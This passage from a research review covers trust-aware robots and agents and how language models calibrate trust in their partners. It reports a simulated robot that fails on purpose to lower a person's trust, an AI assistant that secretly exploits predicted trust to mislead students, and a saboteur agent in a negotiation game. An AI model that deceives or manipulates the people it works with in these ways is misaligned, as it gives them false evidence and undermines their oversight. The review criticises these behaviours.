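*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2023) also accounts for the effect of each choice on future trust. In its model, expected behaviour raises trust by one level. Surprising behaviour also raises it if nobody is watching and the robot reaches its goal, but may lower it if the supervisor is watching. The robot optimises its choices over many tasks, so it may take the slower route now to build the trust that lets it take quicker ones later.

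They tested this with a game in which 79 people each supervised a robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. They lost points if the robot failed while they were not watching. The trust-aware robot behaved as participants expected at the two lowest of four trust levels and took the more efficient but surprising route at the two highest. It did not have to infer trust, because participants reported their trust in a questionnaire after every round.

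By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with a robot that chose between the routes at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the lower-cost route. Trust grew fastest with a robot that always behaved as expected, but Zahedi and Sreedharan report that its average total cost to the team was 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot. The size of this gap is uncertain because the standard deviation they give is too large to be consistent with their test statistic. They also excluded participants who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, who may have been among the most trusting.

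Their method assumes that the robot's map is right. If the corridor has collapsed since the robot last checked, a supervisor who has learned not to watch cannot catch the mistake. Zahedi and Sreedharan acknowledge this and suggest that the robot's calculations include a heavy penalty for unobserved failures. In the medic's case, it might be better for the robot to tell her once that the corridor is open. Their general method allows explanations, with a penalty for giving them, but treats each task as separate, so what a supervisor learns in one does not carry over to the next.

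### Asking for help

These early trust-aware robots had few ways to respond to a person's trust beyond changing the order of their work or the route they took, and later researchers have added other responses.

An agent can also ask for help. In Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, a robot picks objects from grocery shelves while a person supervises. It can try to take an object itself or ask the supervisor to steer its arm, and the supervisor can interrupt an attempt that looks likely to fail. The team earns three points for a success, one for a request for help and none for an interruption, and loses four for a failure.

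Suppose the robot would succeed with probability 0.75. An uninterrupted attempt earns 3 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 1.25 points on average, more than the one point for asking. But if the supervisor interrupts a third of such attempts, the average falls to 0.83 and the robot should ask. The robot's ability is the same in both cases, so the right choice depends on how the supervisor is likely to react.

Mangalindan and colleagues treat trust as a hidden state that can be high or low and estimate it from people's actions. Most participants were more likely to interrupt when their trust was low, especially if obstacles were in the way. The estimates suggest that asking for help with a difficult object can increase trust.

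### Repairing trust and keeping it sufficient

Other research examines what a robot should say after it fails. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) compares apologies, promises, explanations and denials in an experiment on delivering medicine, and uses a hidden-state model to track their effects on trust.

The wider evidence on such messages is mixed, and no method has proved best overall. Webb and Hunt (2026) report in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that apologies work better soon after a failure, and that explanations are less effective when the failure was severe.

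Webb and Hunt's own proposal, published in July 2026, is to keep trust sufficient for the task throughout a mission rather than repair it after a failure. Trust can become insufficient without any failure when the situation requires more of it. After the aftershock, for example, the medic would not go under the beam, even though the robot had done nothing wrong.

Webb and Hunt therefore suggest changing either the level of trust or the level that the task requires. The robot can build trust by completing tasks reliably, or reduce excessive trust by warning people of its limits. The team can also reduce the trust a task requires by giving people more control. A slow robot that maps an empty building might work alone, while a person might take control of an unreliable drone near civilians. Webb and Hunt call this variable autonomy, and want teams to agree before a mission on when control should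 pass between the person and the robot.

Webb and Hunt propose that each robot keep one model of its trust in others and another of their trust in it. Questionnaires would interrupt a dangerous mission, so the robot would estimate others' trust in it from signs such as closer monitoring or less delegation. Webb and Hunt also suggest using movement. In an earlier experiment with 22 participants, Webb and colleagues found that changes in trust were related to how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. The experiment showed only a correlation, and Webb and Hunt have not yet tested the whole proposal in a working team.

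### Why maximising trust is the wrong target

A robot that tried to maximise trust would ignore its own trustworthiness, which trust should match. Chen and colleagues used a simulation without human participants to show why this is a problem. They gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass, so it was better for the person to take the glass herself. They also let the robot fail on purpose with any object.

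The robot that maximised the team's points tried the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If she let it continue, the robot concluded that her trust was too high and deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would step in when it reached for the glass. If she took the can herself, the robot had no need to fail on purpose. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this robot scored −1.36 points on average, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

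The simulation gives good reason not to maximise trust, but failing deliberately is a poor way to reduce it. It gives the person false evidence about the robot's skill with bottles to correct her view of its skill with glasses. Chen and colleagues' robot arm could not speak, but a robot that can should tell her that it will probably drop the glass.

Excessive trust also leads to bad decisions in experiments with people. In Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), *Adjust for Trust*, doctors diagnosed patients using advice from a simulated AI assistant. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Too little trust was also harmful. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of the assistant's correct diagnoses that conflicted with their own first choice, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

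People may not notice that their trust is misplaced when an agent carries out a whole task. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (October 2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that record. By default, the agent built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions, so the model looked almost perfectly accurate but showed nothing about who would leave. Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 submitted work with this kind of error.

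People who delegated more completed more of the task, but were also more likely to submit invalid work. Two designers with little data-science experience submitted everything the task asked for, but neither realised that the data lacked the key information, and neither could explain how their model worked. Participants who understood their work well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others.

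Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with the agent (0.53), but their work was no more complete or valid. An agent designed to increase trust could therefore make its users more confident and satisfied without improving their work.

The study was small and exploratory, and Ma and colleagues did not assign people to different levels of trust or delegation, so it cannot show that either caused the errors. A newer model than the one they used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might avoid this mistake, but the difficulty would remain wherever an agent can produce work that its user cannot check.

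### Using trust against people

An agent that can predict trust can also exploit it. Musaffar and colleagues tested this with 75 students, who answered trivia questions in teams of three with an AI assistant. The assistant secretly predicted how the students' trust would change and used those predictions to mislead them, which made the teams do worse.

The same estimate of trust can help a robot decide when to warn the medic, or help a hostile agent predict when she is least likely to check. How it is used depends on the agent's goal and on who can inspect its decisions. Rewarding the agent for the team's results is not a complete safeguard, because the robot that failed on purpose was trying to improve those results. Designers also need to limit how an agent may influence trust, for example by allowing warnings and forbidding deliberate failures.

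### Effects on team performance

A model can predict trust accurately without improving the team's performance. Guo and Yang compared their model's predictions with people's ratings but did not use the model to control the drones. In Chen and colleagues' study, by contrast, including trust only slightly improved predictions of people's choices (a log-likelihood of −153.4 compared with −156.4, where closer to zero is better). Their trust-aware robot still did clearly better, probably because the model only had to show that risky objects should come last.

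Mangalindan and colleagues ran a more demanding test by comparing their trust-aware robot with one that followed the best policy that ignored trust. The trust-aware robot performed better with human supervisors. *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, a related study from 2024, estimated trust and attention without asking for ratings. Its robot had a median score of 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that always tried to do the job itself, and people interrupted it 16 times in total, compared with 23 for the other robot. The study had only five participants, so these results are encouraging at most.

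Srinivasan and Thomason tested the approach with people who made decisions with an assistant's advice. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses. Each person worked on 30 problems and rated their trust in the assistant after each one. When trust was low, the assistant gave reasons in favour of its advice, and when trust was high, it gave reasons why the advice might be wrong. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause also reduced excessive reliance, but did not help those who relied on the assistant too little.

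These gains depended on asking people how much they trusted the assistant. Srinivasan and Thomason tried several ways of inferring trust from the interactions alone, but none reliably identified when it was low or high. A medic carrying a victim cannot stop to rate their trust, as a doctor at a desk can after every case.

The experiments show that responding to trust can improve performance on narrow tasks, but not that the agent must store trust as a separate quantity. Chen and colleagues describe trust as a compact summary of everything that has happened between the person and the robot. Their comparison robot assumed that a person's belief in its ability never changed, so it could not learn from that history. A robot trained to predict interventions directly from past events might do as well as theirs without a variable for trust.

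## How language-model agents trust their partners

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have no built-in variable for trust, so they show how much an agent can do without one. Companies train them mainly on text, which includes many descriptions of people keeping promises, breaking them and deciding whom to believe. Many models now work as agents that assign tasks and combine answers from people and other models, so they often have to decide which partner to rely on.

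Describing trust, estimating reliability and acting well on that estimate are separate abilities. Suppose a language model assigns jobs in the damaged building. It might correctly explain why two medics have fallen out but misjudge which is more reliable. Or it might judge their reliability correctly but waste time by sending someone to check on the more reliable medic every five minutes.

### Describing trust in a conversation

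In the pilot study *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave four models five conversations between a fictional professor and a student who hopes to do a PhD with him. The instructions included a definition from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, in which trust depends on willingness, competence and safety. After each conversation, the models had to state each person's goals, assess how far the two trusted each other and suggest how to increase that trust.

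In the fourth conversation, the student has missed a second deadline without asking for help. OpenAI's GPT-4o described the trust between the student and the professor as strained, noted that the professor now doubted the student's ability to work alone, and added that both were willing to repair the relationship. That reading is sensible, but after the first conversation GPT-4o had reported a request about research methods that the professor never made.

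The pilot's task was easy. The instructions supplied the theory, and the professor voiced his disappointment openly, so the models needed little more than careful reading. The characters were also fictional, so no later event could prove an assessment wrong. Debnath and colleagues also noticed that their question about increasing trust did not specify whose trust they meant, and that some models answered for one person and some for both.

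In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of trust inside GPT-J-6B, a small, old model. They fed it 100 one-line stories in which one colleague trusts another and 100 in which she does not, then subtracted the model's average internal activity for one set from that for the other. The resulting pattern was closer to the patterns for the concepts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust than to those for the concepts in four other theories. Researchers can therefore find a representation of trust in a network that nobody designed to contain one. But it concerns trust between characters in a story, and the study does not show that the model uses it to decide whether to rely on a partner of its own.

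### What models expect of strangers

Early work on whether models act on trust borrowed the trust game from economics. One player receives $10 and sends any part of it to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much of it to return. A player who sends $6 gives the partner $18 to divide, and comes out ahead only if the partner returns more than a third of it. Xie and colleagues used such games in 2024 to compare language models with people. They found biases that depended on who the partner was, according to the summary by Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*

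*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) measures what 20 models predict a second player will do when they have no information about that player. Each model received the results of five games and predicted what share the next player would return. The researchers used the prediction to simulate five new games, gave the model those results, and repeated this for 30 rounds. Because only five games pass from one round to the next, the influence of the original data fades and the model's default prediction remains.

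People return 37.2% of the tripled amount on average, so each dollar sent brings back about $1.12. GPT-4.1's expectations came closest to the human pattern, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast were lower. These expectations resemble the propensity to trust in Mayer and colleagues' model. The right level depends on who the partners are, so a low expectation is not in itself an error.

When Yan and colleagues described the players to GPT-4.1, its expectations of them varied in line with stereotypes about how warm and competent such people are. The game involved only a few imaginary dollars, but the same tendency could affect real loan applicants if a bank used a model to assess them.

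In *A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, Lerman and Dover (2026) tested more directly how far a model's trust in a described person depends on competence, benevolence and integrity, and how far on demographic traits. They ran 43,200 simulations across five models and five scenarios, and compared the results with the answers of about 1,000 people. In most cases the three qualities strongly predicted the models' trust, much as they do in people. In some cases age, religion and gender also affected it, especially when money was involved.

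Hebrew University's announcement of the study, *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People*, describes the models' judgements as more rigid and less nuanced than people's, with biases that may be harder to detect. The study can reveal such a bias by changing only a person's age. It cannot show whether the models' trust is well calibrated, because the borrowers are fictional and never repay or default on a loan.

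### Picking out the reliable partner

Researchers can check a model's estimates when its partners have track records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions after seeing the answers of several peer language models. The models also saw the peers' answers to five earlier questions. In the simplest version, one of two peers was always right and the other always wrong.

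After training small models on this task, the researchers had the peer with the good record give a wrong answer and the peer with the bad record give the right one. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse. But one model, Qwen 2.5-3B, answered 86.5% of programming questions correctly before the change and 89.2% after it, so it had learned to pick whichever answer looked better and largely ignored the record. When both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 32.4%.

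Splitting the task into two steps made the evidence in the record usable for these small models. The model first received only the record and wrote a profile of the peers. It then received the new question, the peers' answers and its profile, but not the record. Without further training, this raised Qwen's accuracy on programming questions from 50.0% to 75.7% when the peers gave answers without their reasoning. The profile is an explicit partner model because a person can read and edit it.

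Larger models needed less help and identified the reliable peer among four with a precision above 85% without special training. In a harder version, three of the four peers gave answers with deliberately planted errors. Gemini 3 Pro then answered 90% of difficult science questions correctly when it saw only the peers' current answers, and 100% when it also received the peers' past record and wrote a profile.

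That gain is four questions out of 40. It also doesn't show that a strong model needs the profile, because the version without a profile had no access to the record either. Gemini 3 Flash did use the record, since its accuracy fell by more than 40% when the researchers reversed the peers' roles. An agent that has learned whom to trust is therefore vulnerable when a good partner starts to fail.

### Turning an estimate into a decision

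A model told that a partner fails 28% of the time must still decide whether to delegate, check, help or do the work another way. Chu and Huang's benchmark, published in October 2026, tests these decisions in 324 scenarios across 23 kinds of collaboration, including conflicting advice, delegation and responses to alarms. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions in a row about partners who may fail. The instructions state the partners' chances of success, how these may change and all the costs.

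The researchers can therefore calculate the best decision exactly:

total cost of an action = expected cost now + expected cost of the best later decisions

The second term averages over everything the agent might observe after the action, so the calculation includes both what the agent learns from a decision and the decision's payoff.

In one scenario, an agent has three jobs to assign. It can delegate each job to a partner for free or pay for a backup that is certain to succeed:

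| Job | Loss if the partner fails | Fee for the backup |
|---|---|---|
| First job, type X | 4 | 1.8 |
| Second job, type Y | 8 | 2.6 |
| Third job, type X | 12 | 3.5 |

For each type of job, the partner is in good form with probability 0.7 and otherwise in bad form. The partner succeeds 90% of the time in good form and 30% in bad form, so its chance of success on the first job is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Delegating that job loses 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 on average, which is less than the fee of 1.8.

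The agent can also use the first job's result to decide whether to delegate the third. If the partner succeeds, the probability that it is in good form for type X rises to 0.63/0.72 = 0.875. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting its form for type X to even odds, which lowers the probability of good form to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.725. The partner would complete the third job with probability 0.735. Delegating it loses 3.18 on average, less than the backup's price of 3.5, so the agent should delegate again. If the partner fails the first job, the same steps give a success probability of only 0.51 and an average loss of 5.88, so the agent should pay for the backup.

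Delegating the first job has an expected cost of 6.63 over all three jobs, compared with 7.54 for starting with the backup. Of the 0.91 saved, 0.68 comes from the lower expected cost of the first job and 0.23 from what the agent learns for the third. A failure on the second job should not change how much the agent trusts the partner with type X, because the partner's form for type Y is independent of its form for type X. The example thus gives a numerical counterpart to Mayer and colleagues' question "to do what?"

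### How seven models did

Chu and Huang tested seven models, none of which had a dedicated trust component. The table shows how often each model made all three decisions correctly, how often it bought a needless test, and how often it accepted a small immediate loss to learn something worth more later.

| Model | All three decisions right | Needless tests (out of 32) | Paid to learn when it was worth it (out of 15) |
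|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol made ten wrong decisions out of 972. The scores of Qwen and DeepSeek partly reflect how they formatted their answers. The scoring program counted any answer it could not read as wrong and ended the scenario, so Qwen did not reach 98 later decisions and DeepSeek did not reach 82.

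Most of the models responded to evidence about a partner, but their decisions were often too cautious. Chu and Huang tested this with 36 pairs of histories that differed in what had happened or in how the partner worked. Gemini, Sonnet and DeepSeek changed their decision in exactly the pairs where they should have. But both decisions were the best available in only 35 pairs for Gemini, 31 for Sonnet and 34 for DeepSeek.

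One pair involved a choice of contract. The cheapest option overall was to keep the ordinary contract if the partner passed a quality check, and to pay more for a contract that rewards performance if the partner failed. Gemini and Sonnet bought the performance contract after a pass and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure. Both spent more than they needed to each time, but an experimenter who checked only whether they responded to evidence would have concluded that their trust was well calibrated.

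### Tests that are not worth their price

The needless tests come from 74 scenarios in which the agent could pay to test one of two partners before work began. A test is valuable only if its result might change a later decision. For example, a test is worthless to a manager who will hire the same person whatever the result. Testing was a mistake in 32 of the scenarios, but the seven models bought 108 tests in them. Of those tests, 61 would have saved nothing even if they had been free.

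In another scenario, a test is useful but costs more than it saves. An archive team can pay 0.30 to try out an inexperienced contributor who supplies counterexamples. If the agent skips the test and decides well afterwards, its expected cost is 10.009. The test would save 0.046 by improving later decisions, less than a sixth of its price, so buying it raises the expected cost to about 10.26. GPT-5.6 Sol skipped the test, and the other six models bought it.

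The mistake raises the total expected cost by only about 2.5%. Gemini's test succeeded and its later decisions were all correct, so someone who judged it by the final outcome would have thought it was careful and did well. But if an agent ran such tests in every task, they would use up much of the time that delegation is supposed to save.

Some of the same models also passed up information that was worth a small extra immediate cost. In a route-planning scenario, an agent can reserve two advisers' routes at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Reserving both reveals only whether at least one route worked. Relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which improves later decisions enough to lower the expected total cost from 9.282 to 8.681. Sonnet and Haiku reserved both routes.

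In seven pairs of related scenarios, the agent could learn about a partner either through ordinary work or through an explicit audit. Sonnet chose the audit all seven times when that was right, but never made the right first choice when the information came from ordinary work. It was therefore willing to give something up for information, but it apparently treated checking as a separate activity and overlooked what it could learn from a partner's everyday work. That would be a serious weakness in a rescue team, where people learn about one another mostly on the job.

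### Giving models the right probabilities

If the models' main difficulty were estimating reliability, giving them the correct estimate should solve it. Chu and Huang tried this in 24 scenarios by telling the model, before each decision, the exact probability of every state its partners might be in, but not which action was best.

The effect was small. Across the seven models, 18 decisions improved and 10 got worse among 396 comparisons in which both answers were readable. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its 59 comparable decisions and changed three from right to wrong. Haiku corrected six and worsened five. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been right throughout, made one mistake. Most decisions had already been right. Each scenario ran only once, so some of these changes may be random.

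Qwen had the largest apparent gain, from 12 to 20 scenarios entirely right, mostly because it gave more answers in the required format. Only two of its readable decisions improved.

A perfect estimate of a partner's reliability did little for a model that could not work out how to use it. This is the benchmark's most important result on whether an agent needs an explicit estimate. The POMDP that Chen and colleagues built for their table-clearing robot avoids the problem of how to use the estimate because it also calculates the best action.

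### Knowing whom to trust and still failing to agree

The same gap appears when the partners are other language models that can argue and deceive. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, had five agents negotiate projects such as drone deliveries. Each project had five issues with four options each, which made 1,024 possible deals, and a deal needed four of the five votes to pass. One agent was a saboteur with the secret goal of preventing agreement, but every game had at least seven deals that all four honest agents could accept.

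The same agents played 20 games in a row. After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score, and only these scores carried over to the next game. Some agents counted cooperative and obstructive acts and entered the counts into a formula based on the Beta distribution, much as in Guo and Yang's model. Others used a fixed list of criteria or chose the criteria themselves.

The agents were good at finding the saboteur. By the fifth game, they gave it the lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments in the main version of the experiment, depending on the model and the method. The scores alone, however, did not reliably increase the number of agreements. Agreements became more frequent only when the researchers also explained how to use the scores when making proposals and voting. The table shows the results for Grok 4.1 Fast in a version with one hard bargainer, an honest agent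 that holds out for better terms:

| What the agents received | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| No trust scores | 45.5% |
| Trust scores without guidance | 35.5% to 45.0% |
| Guidance with the same score for everyone | 49.0% |
| Guidance with random scores | 55.5% |
| Trust scores with guidance | 58.0% to 68.5% |

To test whether the guidance helped by improving the agents' scores, Sarker and colleagues gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. Agreement still rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so the unguided agents already had useful scores but had failed to act on them.

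An agent can know who the saboteur is and still lose the deal because of the voting rule. The saboteur votes no, so a deal passes only if all four honest agents support it. An honest agent that holds out for better terms therefore defeats the deal, which it could not do alone if everyone were honest. Most failed games included a deal that fell short in this way. The agent that held out had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised that its own vote had become decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

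The guidance is designed-in support, since the researchers worked out in advance how an agent should use the scores. It worked less well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok but often disregarded its scores when voting. Sarker and colleagues focused on these two models because two others reached agreement in about 95% of games without any scores, which left little to improve. A stronger model might need no guidance, but the researchers did not test that.

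### Reliance without a trust component

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that an agent can rely on partners almost optimally without a dedicated trust component. Its decisions also meet the test for an implicit model, because it treated reliable and unreliable partners differently, and correctly, in all 36 pairs of histories. It may have calculated the probabilities in its reasoning before it answered, in which case it briefly held an explicit estimate that no engineer had built in.

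The benchmark makes part of the problem much easier than it is in practice. Sol was given probabilities that a real rescue coordinator would have to estimate, such as a 90% chance that Ana succeeds when she is in good form, or a 40% chance that a night's sleep changes her form. Sol only had to combine them correctly. No people took part. Some of the simulated partners worked differently under close control, but they followed stated rules, whereas a real person's reaction to being checked might be hard to predict, even for that person. Each scenario also ended after three decisions, which is too few for a reputation to form or for a partner's habits to change gradually.

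The results therefore count against the claim that an agent always needs a separate store of trust to rely on its partners well, at least when the rules are known. They provide much less evidence about whether a language model can work out, over weeks, how far to rely on a particular person.

### Adding a partner model that can be revised

In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a community report by researchers on multi-agent systems, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (November 2026) point out that a language model may give a plausible account of someone's intentions without keeping that account consistent or revising it properly when new evidence arrives. Their example is a personal assistant that organises a busy week. The assistant has to tell lasting preferences from temporary constraints and notice when the user's priorities change.

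They suggest pairing the language model with an explicit partner model. The language model would propose interpretations of what people say and do, and the partner model would store each one with its evidence, uncertainty and history. Suppose Ana declines two calls to carry victims. The language model might suggest that she avoids heavy lifting, and the partner model would record this with low confidence and list the two refusals as evidence. If she later mentions that she was stitching a wound both times, the system can withdraw the interpretation but keep the record of her refusals.

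Engineers used to build such partner models largely by hand, which took a lot of work. Mirsky and colleagues expect language models to supply much of the content, though a person or another system would still have to check it. They also want the partner model to distinguish competence from willingness, as Centeio Jorge and colleagues do.

The experiments with language models partly support this proposal. Writing a profile first clearly helped Zhou and colleagues' small models. But Sarker and colleagues' agents gained little from accurate scores until they received guidance, and Chu and Huang's models gained little from exact probabilities. An agent would therefore need a sound way to turn its partner model into decisions. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for decisions that depend on the stored model.

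The need for memory is a more practical argument for the proposal. A language model can reread the whole history of a three-decision scenario, but it may not be able to reread a year of shared work, so the agent has to store something between sessions. It could store a list of events, such as the calls Ana answered, instead of an estimate of how far to trust her. The model would then have to reinterpret the events each time, and might do so inconsistently. A stored estimate avoids this but may outlast the evidence that justified it. Mirsky and colleagues propose keeping the two together, which would let the agent check one against the other.

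Mirsky and colleagues have not tested the combination. They ask for evaluations of whether it helps agents anticipate people's actions, ask for clarification and recover from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners. They write that simulated partners can help find failures, but that only studies with people can show what happens to human learning, trust and autonomy.

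## Commitments, common ground and norms at work

An agent can judge a partner's reliability correctly and still work badly with that partner. The rescue robot might estimate the medic's dependability accurately, yet stop clearing a doorway without telling her. To avoid this, it has to keep track of more than trust, including what it has promised, what she knows and what people in her position expect.

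### When an agent cannot keep its promise

*Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) argues that a commitment exists only when both parties know that one has given an assurance and that the other is counting on it. For example, a robot makes a commitment when it tells a medic that the door will be open by 10:10 and she answers "OK".

Two theories from the 1990s set out what such a commitment involves. Under Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's joint intention theory, a team member who comes to believe that a shared goal is achieved or impossible must make this known to the rest of the team before dropping the goal, whereas an agent working alone can simply drop it. This explains why the robot should tell the medic about a problem. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus's SharedPlans theory builds collaboration out of individual intentions. Each participant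 intends to do its own part and is also committed to its partners being able to do theirs, which explains why the robot should also help the medic get round the problem.

Suppose that at 10:03 a motor in the robot's arm overheats, so that it can lift only small stones. It should then do the following:

1. Compare its progress with its promise. The robot can do this only if it has a record of what it promised, to whom and by when. If it stored only its current action, it would notice the faulty motor but not that someone was counting on the door.
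2. Work out what has failed. If there is another way into the room, the team can still reach the victim, and only the robot's part of the plan is lost.
3. Tell the medic immediately, so that she can treat someone else in the meantime.
4. Check that she has understood. Over a radio that sometimes loses messages, whoever spoke last can never be certain of having been heard, so perfect mutual knowledge is out of reach. In practice, an acknowledgement has to be enough.
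5. Help to save the plan, for example by asking a second robot to move the slab.
6. Agree on a new commitment, or have her release it from the old one, so that they don't go on working from different plans.

These steps require little more than a to-do list with a name and a time beside each item, not an estimate of trust. An engineer can program the duty to give notice beforehand, but the agent can't apply that rule without a record of its promises. The case for an explicit record is therefore stronger for commitments than for trust, although a language-model agent might find its promises by rereading the conversation.

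Keeping track of the partner's side of the plan is harder. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a driver-assistance system that detects heavy traffic on a road past a pharmacy. A warning is useful if the driver plans to stop there and distracting if she doesn't, and the system may not know her plan. With Ece Kamar, they extended SharedPlans to cases where an agent does not know which of several plans a person is following. They also found a class of tasks in which the agent needs to reason only about the partner's actions that affect its own. The robot would have to predict when the medic will reach the door, but not which bandage she will use.

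### Predictions and obligations

Philosophers disagree about what a commitment adds to a prediction. On the functional account, which Fernandez Castro and colleagues take from John Michael and Elisabeth Pacherie, commitments exist to reduce partners' uncertainty about whether the other wants to take part, how they will divide the work, and whether they both know that they agree on these things. On the normative account, a commitment also creates an obligation that one partner may demand the other meet. Someone who breaks a commitment can expect reproach, whereas Kant would only have surprised the people of Königsberg if he had skipped the walk they predicted.

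Fernandez Castro and colleagues treat the accounts as complementary and apply both to Rackham, a robot that guided visitors round the Space City museum between 2002 and 2005. Rackham recorded its commitment to the tour and its beliefs that the visitor knew of this commitment and had agreed to come. But it used these records mostly when setting up a tour and hardly at all during the tour itself. Its designers noticed that visitors lost interest unless the robot kept checking that they were there and showed that it knew where they were.

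The researchers therefore propose that a guide robot maintain two expectations throughout the tour: that the visitor will follow and that the robot will match the visitor's pace. The robot would ask the visitor to follow, watch whether he does, and make small movements back and forth to show that it is still waiting for him. If he falls behind, it would stop, look back, and then go over to ask whether everything is all right. If the robot went too fast, it would have to recognise a shout of "Wait for me!", apologise and slow down.

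They had not built this system, so there is no evidence that visitors would prefer it. Designers could also build in much of its behaviour with rules, such as stopping whenever the visitor is more than three metres behind. The normative account adds the question of who is at fault, which determines who should apologise. It is less convincing when the visitor is at fault. A man who stops to look at a rocket has hardly wronged the robot. The functional account is enough to explain why the robot should wait for him, and reminding him of his obligations might well annoy him.

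### When each side waits for the other

A promise creates no expectation if the other person didn't hear it, so commitments depend on common ground. *Social planning for social HRI* (Sonenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car and a pedestrian who reach an intersection at the same time. The safe plan for each is to let the other go first, so neither moves.

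The car's decision to give way is not enough, because the pedestrian cannot see it. If she guesses that the car is giving way but doubts that it has detected her, she still waits. If she has seen it signal but the car cannot tell that she has, it may interpret her hesitation as a sign that it can go, and start just as she steps out. Two people would settle this with eye contact and a nod, because each can see that the other has seen the signal. Both then know who will go first and that the other knows it too.

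Researchers call such beliefs about beliefs "nested". The car would have to track where the pedestrian is, whether she has noticed the car, what she thinks it will do, and whether she knows it has detected her. It would also have to take into account who she is. A young child may not be able to judge what a driver believes, so the car should be more cautious with a child, even one who seems to be looking straight at it.

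The computation needed to plan with nested beliefs grows quickly. If each party can go, wait or signal, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of five moves, and several combinations of beliefs could explain each one. Sonenberg and colleagues have worked on more efficient planning methods. They also point out that people avoid much of this reasoning by relying on roles and stereotypes, and they want agents to be able to do the same.

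Designers can sometimes create common ground without requiring either party to model the other's mind. A traffic light does this when both parties can see it. A lamp on the car that means "I have stopped for you" might partly do the same, once people had learned what it meant. The parties need nested beliefs where no such convention exists, or where someone may not know it.

Gal and Grosz note that a self-driving car and the people it meets on the road are not a team, because they share no overall goal. A car and a pedestrian at an intersection have made no commitments to each other, but they still need common ground to get across.

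### Whether an agent must be social from the start

Dignum, Hofstede and Prada (2014), in *From Autistic to Social Agents*, argue that adding social abilities to an agent piece by piece cannot make it truly social. An engineer would be taking this approach by giving an existing agent a list of promises, and later a model of what its partner knows. They criticise a standard design in which an agent forms beliefs, adopts goals and plans how to reach them, with any social abilities added as extra modules. They say people are "social at the base", and agents meant to interact naturally with people should be too.

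One example from Dignum and colleagues is an academic who has to deliver a review by 25 November. The work takes a lot of time and there is little penalty for being late, so a reviewer who weighed only practical gains and losses would often miss the deadline. Most reviewers comply because they want to be respected members of the committee. Dignum and colleagues therefore want agents to have social motives. They draw on the psychologist David McClelland, who distinguished the motives of achievement, power, affiliation and avoidance, and they say that most existing agents have only the achievement motive, and only in its practical form. They also say that when researchers added norms to agents that lacked this social basis, each group did it differently, and it was often unclear how the resulting agents worked.

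According to Gal and Grosz, early research on collaboration showed that the necessary abilities "could not be patched on" and required different ways of representing plans and making decisions. This supports only part of the argument, because an agent can represent plans as shared without wanting anyone's respect.

The stronger claim is weak mainly because it draws conclusions about how engineers must build agents from why people follow norms. A reviewer may meet a deadline to protect her reputation, but a program needs only the date. Some human motives would also be undesirable in a machine. McClelland's power motive includes trying to influence others and gain status over them, and a robot that wanted influence over the medic would be a worse partner. Dignum and colleagues expect the wish for good relationships to keep the power motive in check, but a designer can leave the power motive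 out.

Dignum and colleagues also concede that not every agent needs all these social elements and that a simple model of a person's role is often enough, which brings their position closer to that of their critics. A customer, for example, can deal with a shopkeeper by knowing what shopkeepers generally do.

Another objection is that agents have no social needs of their own. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out that human colleagues need rapport, emotional support and help repairing conflicts, while AI partners don't. People can therefore be brief with an agent, but this doesn't mean the agent can ignore people's needs.

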